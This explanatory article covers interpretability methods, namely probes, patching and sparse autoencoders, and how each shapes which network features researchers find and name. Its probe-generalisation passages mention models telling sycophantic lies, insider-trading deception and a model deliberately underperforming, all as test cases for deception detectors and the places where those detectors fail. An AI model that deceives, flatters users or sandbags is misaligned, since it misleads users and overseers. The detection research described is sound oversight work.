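# How interpretability methods shape which internal features researchers can identify and name

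## What is a feature, and how do researchers look for one?

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from data. Engineers choose the training procedure, which sets millions or billions of internal numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how a trained network gets from its input to its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces the field to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that units inside a network can come to encode recognisable properties of the things it has learned about.

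Researchers mostly report what they find as features. One team found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Another studied a network trained on moves from the board game Othello and found features for whose piece is on which square. A network's feature vocabulary is the set of named features that researchers use to describe it at a given time. Researchers find each feature with a tool, and a different tool might have turned up a different feature or suggested another name for the same one. To judge how much of the vocabulary is due to the network and how much to the tool, readers first need to know what the tools work on.

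### Activations, neurons and directions

A network computes in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. The list at one layer for one input position is called an activation. In a language model, each position holds one token (a word or piece of a word), and its activation usually has several thousand numbers. A neuron is one unit of a hidden layer (a layer between input and output), and it outputs a single number.

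Most current language models are transformers. At each position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez and colleagues write it out as a sum:

h(L) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(L) + MLP(L)]

Here h(0) is the vector that stands for the token at the start, and each bracket holds what one layer adds through its attention module and its multilayer perceptron. Attention modules mostly carry information from one position to another. The perceptrons work on one position at a time, and they contain the neurons. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.)

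The coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, so an individual coordinate need not mean anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the argument for spaces of this kind. If we multiply the vectors by an invertible matrix and build its inverse into the weights that come next, we get an identical model with completely different coordinates. This doesn't work inside a perceptron, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron's output separately, so it makes sense to ask what an individual neuron responds to.

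Neurons were the obvious place to look first. Some neurons, such as the curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1, are monosemantic, meaning they respond to one recognisable thing. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention module, and concludes that networks do not naturally divide along the lines of their architecture.

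Most researchers look for directions. A direction is a vector in activation space, and moving an activation along it is supposed to increase or decrease some property. The classic example comes from word embeddings, which represent single words as vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". The linear representation hypothesis generalises this example. Under this hypothesis, a concept has a direction such that adding it to an activation pushes the network's behaviour towards the concept, and projecting an activation onto it measures how much of the concept is present.

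The hypothesis is false if it covers every concept, since some language models represent the days of the week on a circle, for example. A version that covers only some concepts is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of them. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* and propose that researchers state the claim for one model, one location in it, one feature and one dataset. The choice of dataset matters even for the arithmetic with kings and queens. GloVe, a well-known set of word embeddings, scored 75% on one test of such analogies and below 30% on a larger one.

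If features are directions, a network can have more of them than it has neurons. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use this extra room by letting feature directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a tiny network that had to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were active on nearly every input, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When they were absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but this does little harm as long as few features are active together.

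Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because there would be fewer neurons than features. But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Barez and colleagues cite work in which they appeared even though there were enough neurons for every feature, and still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

### What counts as a feature

The word "feature" has no settled definition, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, calls the notion "central yet elusive". Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions and found a problem with each. If a feature is any function of the input, then "cat plus car" is a feature, though it looks more like a mixture of two. If a feature must be a property that humans understand, the definition excludes whatever AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structures, may have discovered before any chemist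 did. They loosely defined a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, and admitted that this is slightly circular.

Later papers define "feature" in different ways. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) uses the word for a property of the input that humans can interpret and that the activations encode. For example, given the token "dog", a model may extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues use it for a direction or a larger subspace, and leave open whether that direction or subspace means anything. The 2024 safety review treats a feature as a basic unit of the network's own representations that cannot be split into simpler factors. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*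 (2025), a feature is a number, such as the output of one neuron or of one entry in a learned dictionary.

The definition a researcher uses determines what counts as a feature. Suppose a classifier can read from an activation whether the subject of a sentence is singular, but nothing later in the network uses this information. If features are encoded properties of the input, the network has this feature. It doesn't under Barez and colleagues' definition, which requires a feature to be causally relevant to the concept as well as predictive of it. Or suppose a dictionary entry becomes active on inputs with nothing evident in common. It counts as a feature if features are numbers, but not if they have to be interpretable. Barez and colleagues support both answers in the same text, since they allow for concepts that have no natural human description but then introduce features as representations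 of human-interpretable concepts.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) avoids some of the confusion by using separate names for the pattern in the input, the vector that encodes it and the number that measures its strength. It is similarly best to reserve "feature" for a property that somebody claims a network represents, "direction" for a vector, and "latent" for an entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a tool described below. Researchers then have to check whether a given latent matches a feature.

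### Starting from a word or from a structure

Sharkey and colleagues divide interpretability methods by where the researcher starts. A researcher can propose a concept and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it, or take the network apart and then try to say what each part does.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a labelled property from activations. Because training requires labels, the researcher names the property before looking for it. High accuracy doesn't mean much without controls.

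A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. It is trained without labels, so its latents have no names, and someone has to look at what activates each one and describe it.

In activation patching, a researcher replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run and measures how the output changes. The researcher chooses the two inputs, and any name for the result comes from the difference between them.

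With each of these tools, it is easy to confuse which structure the tool can detect with which word a researcher can attach to that structure. Joshi and colleagues illustrate detection with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Nobody can tell them apart by looking at them or weighing them, but anyone can with a magnet. The Othello network shows that the choice of words can also determine what a tool detects. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes trained on "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, reached 99%. Both experiments used the same kind of network and the same kind of probe, with different labels.

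### Two concepts in two dimensions

A made-up example shows how much the tools' results can differ even when the network is fully known. Suppose that an activation has two numbers. Concept A adds the vector a = (1, 0) when it is present in the input, and concept B adds b = (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, and they overlap, with a cosine of 0.6. (This is not superposition, because there are only as many features as dimensions.) Four kinds of input are equally common. An input with neither concept gives the activation (0, 0), A alone gives (1, 0), B alone gives (0.6, 0.8), and both together give (1.6, 0.8).

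| Procedure | Result | In terms of a and b |
|---|---|---|
| Least-squares probe for A | (1, −0.75) | 1.56a − 0.94b |
| Difference of means for A | (1, 0) | a |
| First principal component | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.56(a + b) |
| Sparsest exact dictionary, two entries | (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) | a, b |
| Sparsest exact dictionary, three entries | (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8), (1.6, 0.8) | a, b, a + b |
| Patching A against neither | (1, 0) | a |
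| Patching A against B | (0.4, −0.8) | a − b |

All of these results are correct. The probe's weights, for example, are the right ones for detecting whether A is present. The probe must output 1 when A is present and 0 when it is absent, whether or not B is present, so its weights w must satisfy w·a = 1 and w·b = 0. Only w = (1, −0.75) satisfies both. The second weight cancels the 0.6 that B contributes to the first coordinate. It doesn't reflect what A adds, because the second coordinate of a is zero.

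The difference of means is the average activation with A, (1.3, 0.4), minus the average without it, (0.3, 0.4). B occurs in half of each group, so it cancels out and the result is a. This correctly gives what A adds to an activation, but it is a poorer detector of A than the probe's direction. The closest inputs with and without A are 0.4 apart along a and 0.8 apart along the probe's direction, so half as much noise is enough to confuse them along a. The difference of means also depends on the balance of the data. If B occurred in three quarters of the inputs with A and one quarter of those without it, the difference of means would be a + 0.5b, while the probe's weights would not change.

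*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) raised the issue for brain imaging, where a surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a function originates. The two vectors are related through the covariance matrix of the activations. Multiplying the probe's weights by this matrix gives what researchers call the probe's activation pattern, which in this example is (0.25, 0), a multiple of a. Researchers can also reverse the regression and predict activations from properties. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) calls this an encoding probe, as opposed to the usual decoding probe, and treats the two as answers to complementary questions.

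Researchers who work on language models use the same name for both vectors. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists logistic regression (the usual way to train a probe) and the difference of means as the two standard ways to estimate a concept's direction. Researchers then use that direction both to measure the concept and to intervene on it. The choice of method can matter a great deal for intervention. In the example, adding the probe's weights to an activation adds A and also removes B at 60% of that strength.

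In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe the same geometry for truth and a second feature that overlaps with it. To test the consequences, they shifted LLaMA-2-13B's activations on false statements. A score of 1 meant that the model then labeled those statements true as confidently as it labeled true ones. With directions learned from statements about cities, logistic regression scored 0.13 and the difference of means scored 0.77, although the two methods classified the test statements about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were 0.55 and 0.58, so the size of the gap varies between models.

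Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a series of directions between the difference of means and the probe in three models. They scored detection by how often a random example with the concept ranks above one without it. The best directions for detection were closer to the probe and scored 96–98%, compared with 60–89% for the difference of means. For truthfulness, however, the difference of means was better at changing behaviour. With disturbance to unrelated text held equal, the best probe had only 21–64% of its effect. For sentiment, the best probe changed behaviour about as well as the difference of means.

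The vectors can differ more in language models than in the two-dimensional example, where the probe has a cosine of 0.8 with a. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports results for 150 probes on two language models. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its activation pattern was 0.30 for one model and 0.23 for the other. The activation pattern and the difference of means were almost the same vector, with a cosine of 0.99.

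Principal component analysis uses no labels. Its first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, which here is (0.89, 0.45), exactly halfway between a and b. It accounts for 80% of the variance, and keeping each activation's position along it loses less than keeping any other single number. This direction matches neither concept, and nothing in the calculation would make it do so. The two components can't match a and b as a pair either, because components must be perpendicular and a and b are not.

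A dictionary must rebuild every activation exactly as a sum of entries with non-negative weights, using as few entries at a time as possible. If the dictionary has two entries, the best choice is a and b, in either order and at any length. The empty input then needs no entries, A alone and B alone need one each, and both together need two, for an average of 1 across these four cases. The entries match the features, as one would hope, and SAEs can achieve this. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on four artificial features that occurred independently of each other in *A is for Absorption*, and it recovered all four.

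Exact rebuilding alone would not have singled out a and b. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) explains that one can mix the entries of a linear dictionary with any invertible matrix, undo the mixing in the weights, and get the same activations. Researchers require sparsity to choose among these alternatives. In this example, even sparsity leaves a tie unless the weights are non-negative. If negative weights were allowed, the entries a and a + b would be equally sparse, because B alone would need two entries, (a + b) minus a, but "both" would need only one.

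If the dictionary gains a third entry, the sparsest use for it is a + b, a latent for "A and B together". No input then needs more than one entry, and the average number of active entries per input falls from 1 to 0.75. The larger dictionary scores better on the researcher's chosen measure, which doesn't account for how many concepts there really are. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the same incentive with colours and shapes. When red things are often triangles, using one latent for "red triangle" is sparser than using separate latents for "red" and "triangle". The amount of sparsity also matters. In toy experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an SAE learned the true features when it was allowed as many active latents as there were active features, and mixed features together when it was allowed too few or too many.

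The third entry also changes the description of the first, even though the first entry's vector is still exactly a. The latent for a is now inactive whenever B is present too, so a person who names it from the inputs that activate it ought to write "A without B".

Patching depends more obviously on the pair of inputs. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that subtracting one member of a pair from the other cancels whatever they share. An input with A and an input with neither A nor B differ by a. An input with A and an input with B differ by a − b = (0.4, −0.8), which is the right vector for studying what separates A from B, but not for studying A itself.

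The output may not show which of these a researcher has found. Suppose the rest of the network responds only to A, which it reads with the weights (1, −0.75). Then both patches change the output by exactly 1, and the measurement doesn't show that one of them also changed B. A researcher could label either vector, or the probe's weights, "the A direction". Anyone can check which label fits in this example because a is specified, but nobody has such a specification for a language model.

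## Can a probe find a concept that nobody specified in advance?

A researcher has to name a concept before training a probe for it, so Sharkey and colleagues conclude that probes can only identify concepts that researchers were already looking for. Some researchers have tried to avoid this limitation by training probes without labels, and others by labeling so many concepts that little is left out.

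### Training a probe

Linear probes date from 2016, when Alain and Bengio trained linear classifiers on the activations of two image-recognition networks to predict what was in the image (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*).

Suppose that the concept is truth. The researcher collects statements and labels each one 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The network processes the statements, and the researcher records one activation h for each, typically at the last token in a chosen layer. Some of the labelled activations go into a test set. With the rest, the researcher fits a weight vector w and a number b in the formula

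p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here p(h) is the probability that the probe assigns to "true". Training adjusts w and b so that these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, and leaves the network unchanged. Accuracy on the test set shows whether the probe also works on statements it was not trained on.

This probe is linear because it depends on h only through one weighted sum. A nonlinear probe is a small network, usually with one hidden layer, that can combine the numbers in h in more complicated ways. The datasets are small by machine learning standards. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) used 5,000 examples with each concept and 5,000 without it.

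### What a high score shows

A high probe score shows that a researcher can decode the property from the activations. It doesn't show that the network uses the property, which researchers can only test with an intervention. It doesn't even show that the network computed the property, because all the information in the activations was already in the input, and a powerful enough probe could compute the property itself.

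Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to compare a probe's accuracy with its ability to memorise. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. These tags follow no rule, so a probe can only get them right by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

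A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe could memorise nearly arbitrary tags, so its success on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy also changed which ELMo layer looked better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

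Control tasks have problems too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they look nothing like language, because they always give a word the same tag, while a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when researchers replaced the trained network with a random one. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as on what the probe can memorise.

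A selective probe may still be detecting something else that is correlated with the target property, so Barez and colleagues go too far when they say that high selectivity shows that the activations genuinely encode the target. Researchers now often design controls for a particular alternative explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a probe could have scored well by identifying which position an activation came from, because some positions had higher success rates. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes beat their controls.

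Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, generalises this by asking what a simple description of the input already predicts. This is the floor, and the most that anyone could predict from the full input is the ceiling. A probe's normalised score is the share of the gap that it covers:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Earlier researchers had trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations, with accuracies of 94–98%. Garg trained a classifier on short sequences of letters or words from the same conversations, and it scored 92–98%. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so the probes' accuracy isn't enough to establish whether the model represents the attributes.

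Restricting the probe to a weighted sum, which makes it a linear probe, doesn't remove the problem. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) ran pairs of numbers through a network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe could recover the pairs from its activations almost perfectly, just as it could from a trained network. The networks differed when the researchers instead predicted the activations from the pairs. The pairs explained only about 20% of the variance in the random network's activations, but over 99% in a network trained with a penalty on large weights.

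### Black and white, mine and yours

Othello-GPT is a good test case because a short program can compute the right labels. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million random but legal games of Othello, each written as a list of the squares played. The network never saw a board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation couldn't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% for a network trained without all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

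They then trained probes to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes did well but linear probes did poorly, so Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation wasn't a simple linear one. A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network using the labels described earlier, "mine" and "yours", instead of black and white.

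| Experiment | Labels | Probe | Lowest error rate in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Black, white, empty | Linear | 20.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 1.7% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Black, white, empty | Linear | 25.0% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 1.3% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 0.4% |

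The choice of labels affects whether a linear probe can succeed. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. If the network has one direction for m and another for t, a linear probe can recover either value or their sum, but not their product. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, so it can recover the colours from a network that doesn't represent them linearly.

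The linear probes' error rates fit this explanation. Always guessing "empty" was wrong 47% of the time, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed each disc's colour at random would be wrong about 23.5% of the time, which is close to the linear probes' error rate. Their accuracy relative to Garg's floor is also consistent with it. The floor is the 80% accuracy of a classifier based on who placed each disc, ignoring later captures that change its colour. The linear probe for black and white reached only 74%, while the one for "mine" and "yours" covered 92% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy.

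The information about the board was there in both experiments, and Nanda and colleagues say their results don't contradict the earlier ones. But the relabelling changed the description of the network from a nonlinear representation of colour to a linear representation of ownership. The new labels didn't come from a probe. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains that people might not think of them because most people picture the board in black and white, whereas the network predicts moves for both players in turn. With the relative labels, linear probes succeeded even on an Othello-GPT with a single layer.

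Researchers have since added labels for this network's features one at a time. Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes could also detect which discs the latest move had flipped. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) trained probes for whether a square had just been played. The list is probably incomplete. Late in the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board, and Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may then rely on simpler properties, such as whether an empty square is surrounded by the player's own discs. *MetaOthello* (2026) changes the rules of the game so that the same moves lead to different boards, which complicates the labels further.

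The type of probe can limit the vocabulary as well. With 64 squares and three labels, the linear probes give 192 directions, which don't show that "mine on A4" and "mine on A5" have anything in common. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a probe with one vector for each square, one vector for each label, and a rule for combining them. It reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters as the linear probes. It also recovered some of the board's layout. About 60% of the squares with the most similar vectors were neighbours on the board. Two control probes, one trained on random boards and one on artificial activations, recovered much less of the layout. So a probe can reveal structure that isn't in its labels. But the researchers had to know in advance that the board consists of squares and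 colours, and they don't claim that the network stores the board in this form.

### True, false and neither

No program can compute whether an arbitrary statement is true, so researchers choose the statements and take the labels from reference works or their own knowledge. A truth probe may therefore learn any property that distinguishes the true statements in the training set from the false ones.

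A probe trained to detect truth may instead detect a property that coincides with truth in its training data. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple statements without "not" separated true from false almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. Between layers 4 and 10, the same probes got negated statements almost exactly backwards. In the middle layers, they handled both kinds. This would make sense if the early layers encode something like whether the things in a statement belong together. Paris and France do, so such a probe would label "Paris is not in France" true. Without negated statements, the training data couldn't separate this property from truth.

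Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to the labels used to train probes. A probe with two labels places every statement somewhere between true and false, even if the model has no information about it. Probes also depend on the assumption that a model's knowledge agrees with the researcher's labels, and most read only the last token, which may no longer contain the evidence of truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a third label, "neither", for statements about things they had made up, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They trained one probe for each label against the other two, let training pick out the informative tokens, and combined the three probes into one classifier.

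They compared this classifier with existing methods on 16 language models, using statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. They let the two-label probes abstain when uncertain and counted abstentions as "neither", but the probes still often confidently classified the made-up statements as true or false. The new classifier was more accurate and transferred better from one subject to another.

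In a two-label probe, the direction for "false" is always the opposite of the direction for "true". The third label also let Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad fit the two directions separately, and they found that the directions were not opposites. They concluded that models don't represent truth and falsehood as two ends of one axis.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the angle alone. Suppose that true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and made-up ones at (0, 1). Truth and falsehood are then exact opposites, but each probe must also exclude the made-up statements. The probes that separate the groups by the widest margin have weights (1, −1) for "true" and (−1, −1) for "false", which are perpendicular. Here the angle shows that made-up statements don't lie midway between true and false ones, but not whether truth and falsehood share an axis.

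The name "neither" is also questionable. All the statements with this label contain invented names, so the probe may be detecting unfamiliar words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that researchers still need to check whether made-up statements are a good stand-in for facts a model doesn't know.

### Testing a probe on new kinds of data

A probe that relies on an accidental pattern in its training data should fail on data without that pattern. Garg applied this reasoning to the datasets from *The Geometry of Truth*. On statements that compare two numbers, a classifier given only sequences of letters and words scored 97–99%, so a high score from a probe trained and tested on those statements is weak evidence that it detects anything beyond the wording. When Garg trained the same classifier on the number statements and tested it on translations from Spanish to English, it scored no better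 than chance. The probes still scored 97%, which is far better evidence that they detect something other than the wording.

Other transfers fail. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe on Llama-3.3-70B for each of five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. But on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its earlier answer to agree with the user, the probes ranked an honest answer above a lie only about 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. Yet a single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one. Ying and colleagues infer that a model has truth directions of many degrees of generality, and that a general direction can exist even when a probe fails to transfer.

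The joint probe's success doesn't prove that there is a general concept either. If truth moved activations along one direction for facts and along a perpendicular direction for sycophantic answers, the sum of the two directions could classify both. Success on a domain absent from the probe's training data would be stronger evidence. Probes generalize this way across the five kinds of truth, but not to sycophantic lies.

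In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) studied why deception probes fail on new data. The directions the probes weighted most seemed to encode superficial features of the training examples. Yoo and Skapars split the activations into principal components and had a language model judge, from the examples at the two ends of each component, whether it expressed a kind of deception that would transfer. In an insider trading scenario, retraining on the best-rated components closed 78% of the gap to a probe trained on the test data, but it closed only 25% in a scenario where a model deliberately underperforms.

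Probes for other concepts often transfer poorly too. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for how well a learner writes a language lost 37.9% of their performance on new collections of texts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes have difficulty with long inputs and multi-turn conversations. According to the overview in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), paraphrases and typing errors can disrupt truth probes, while training on diverse datasets improves transfer.

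A lower score doesn't always mean the probe was reading the wrong thing. In one of Garg's experiments, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on new data, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about the target. The probe's share of the available gap hardly changed.

### Probing without labels

Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method in 2022 that seemed to avoid labels altogether. Contrast-consistent search starts from questions with two possible answers and turns each into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Burns and colleagues reasoned that if a model has beliefs, they should behave like probabilities, so the probabilities of the two texts should add up to 1. They normalised the activations to remove the obvious difference between "Yes" and "No", and trained a linear probe to minimise

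[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

where x⁺ is the text with "Yes" and x⁻ is the text with "No". The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this objective isn't specific to knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they contain the letter "e", there is a probe that outputs 1 for x⁺ and 0 for x⁻ when the property is present, and the reverse when it is absent. Both terms of the objective are then zero for every question, so no probe can do better. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe or that a linear probe could produce these outputs.

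Farquhar and colleagues tested whether methods that use no labels could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The methods did this well with ordinary prompts. The researchers then added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Probes that differed only in their random starting weights could pick out different properties. In another version, the prompt said what a character named Alice thought of the review, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

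In a sense, these probes did find a concept that nobody had specified to them. But a researcher who didn't know about the added words would have wrongly called it "sentiment" or "knowledge", because that was what the experiment was meant to find. Researchers need labeled data to check the name and to decide which side of the probe means "true".

Principal component analysis of the differences between paired activations is a simpler method that does almost as well as contrast-consistent search on the original tasks. The same words also led it to the wrong feature. This suggests that the results depend mostly on the pairs, which a researcher has to construct. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with more natural distractions. When political statements differed in both accuracy and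 leaning, most methods picked up the leaning, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. Combining several probes trained without labels helped only sometimes.

The method can still work when the most prominent difference happens to be the one the researcher wants. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025), researchers compared pairs of texts for quality or common sense. Probes trained without labels agreed with human judges more closely than prompting did in almost every case, and probes trained with labels did better still.

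### Training many probes

Fixing the concept in advance is useful because the hypothesis can then fail. The claim that Othello-GPT represents black and white linearly was precise enough for an experiment to contradict it, and anyone could test "mine" and "yours" on the same activations. A description written after looking at the results is harder to refute because the writer can fit it to them.

Probes also take little compute to train. A linear probe for one label on Othello-GPT has only 512 weights, and a researcher can reuse stored activations for any number of concepts. Labelling used to take the most work, but language models can now do it. For *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a language model generated between 8,296 and 15,350 examples for each of four concepts (ambition, investigation, democracy and envy), and a prompted classifier then relabelled them to catch mistakes.

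Language models can also draw up the list of concepts. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), researchers used a language model to tag chunks of documents, grouped similar tags into a library of concepts, and trained another model to apply the library to new text. They built this system to supervise the training of language models, but its labels could also train thousands of probes without anyone having to think of each concept individually.

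Such a library would still be biased toward concepts visible in a text. A model that read a list of Othello moves might tag it "board games", but it would be unlikely to tag each square "mine" or "yours". To produce those labels, somebody had to think of reconstructing the board after every move and keeping track of whose turn it was.

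## What decides which features a sparse autoencoder finds?

Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without naming any concepts first, but they have to decide how the encoder computes the latents, how to limit the number that are active at once, and which activations to train on. These decisions make some features much easier to find than others.

### Training an autoencoder

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of numbers z, one for each latent, and the decoder uses z to rebuild the activation:

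z = g(Wᵀx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Training sets W, b, D and c. Each column of D is one entry of the dictionary, and Dz adds up the entries in the amounts given by z. The function g sets most of the numbers in z to zero. Training minimises the sum, over all activations, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λR(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. R(z) measures how active the latents are, and the researcher sets λ, which controls how heavily that activity is penalized. Researchers usually also cap the length of the dictionary entries at 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every latent and doubling every entry.

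Three versions of g are common. In this table, v stands for Wᵀx + b, and the last column shows each version's output for the same four numbers.

| Variant | Value of a latent | Penalty R(z) | Result for v = (3, 1, 0.4, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | v if v > 0, otherwise 0 | Sum of the latents | (3, 1, 0.4, 0) |
| TopK, with k = 1 | v if it is positive and among the k largest, otherwise 0 | None | (3, 0, 0, 0) |
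| JumpReLU, with threshold 0.5 | v if v is above the threshold, otherwise 0 | Number of active latents | (3, 1, 0, 0) |

TopK needs no sparsity penalty because it limits the number of active latents directly. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of activations, so some activations can use more latents than others.

Suppose a feature adds a vector of length a to an activation and one dictionary entry points in that direction. In a ReLU SAE, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, where z is the entry's activation and λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. This loss is smallest at z = a − λ/2, so the SAE underestimates the feature by λ/2 and leaves it out if it is weaker than λ/2. JumpReLU's penalty doesn't shrink the feature, but recording the feature lowers the loss only if a² is greater than λ. TopK can leave out a feature of any strength if k stronger ones are present.

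Frequency matters too when there are more features than latents. In a ReLU SAE, a latent for a feature of strength a that occurs in a share p of activations lowers the average loss by p(a − λ/2)². If the sparsity coefficient λ is 1, a feature of strength 4 in 1% of activations lowers the loss by about 0.12, while a feature of strength 1 in 10% of activations lowers it by only 0.025. Neither figure depends on how the feature affects the network's output, so an SAE can leave out a weak feature that determines the next word and include a strong one that no later layer uses.

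### Which concepts can have a latent of their own

In classical sparse coding, an algorithm searches for the best z for each activation separately. An SAE has to compute z in a single layer, which rules out many solutions. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, describe this as two nested optimisation problems. The outer problem is to minimise the loss above. The inner problem determines which z the outer one has to work with:

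z = the member of S closest to Wᵀx + b

S is a set of permitted lists, and finding the member closest to a given list is called a projection onto S. For ReLU, S contains every list without negative numbers. Given (3, 1, 0.4, −2), ReLU returns the closest such list, (3, 1, 0.4, 0). For TopK, the lists must also have at most k non-zero numbers. JumpReLU combines ReLU with a second projection, onto lists of zeros and ones, which turns each latent on or off.

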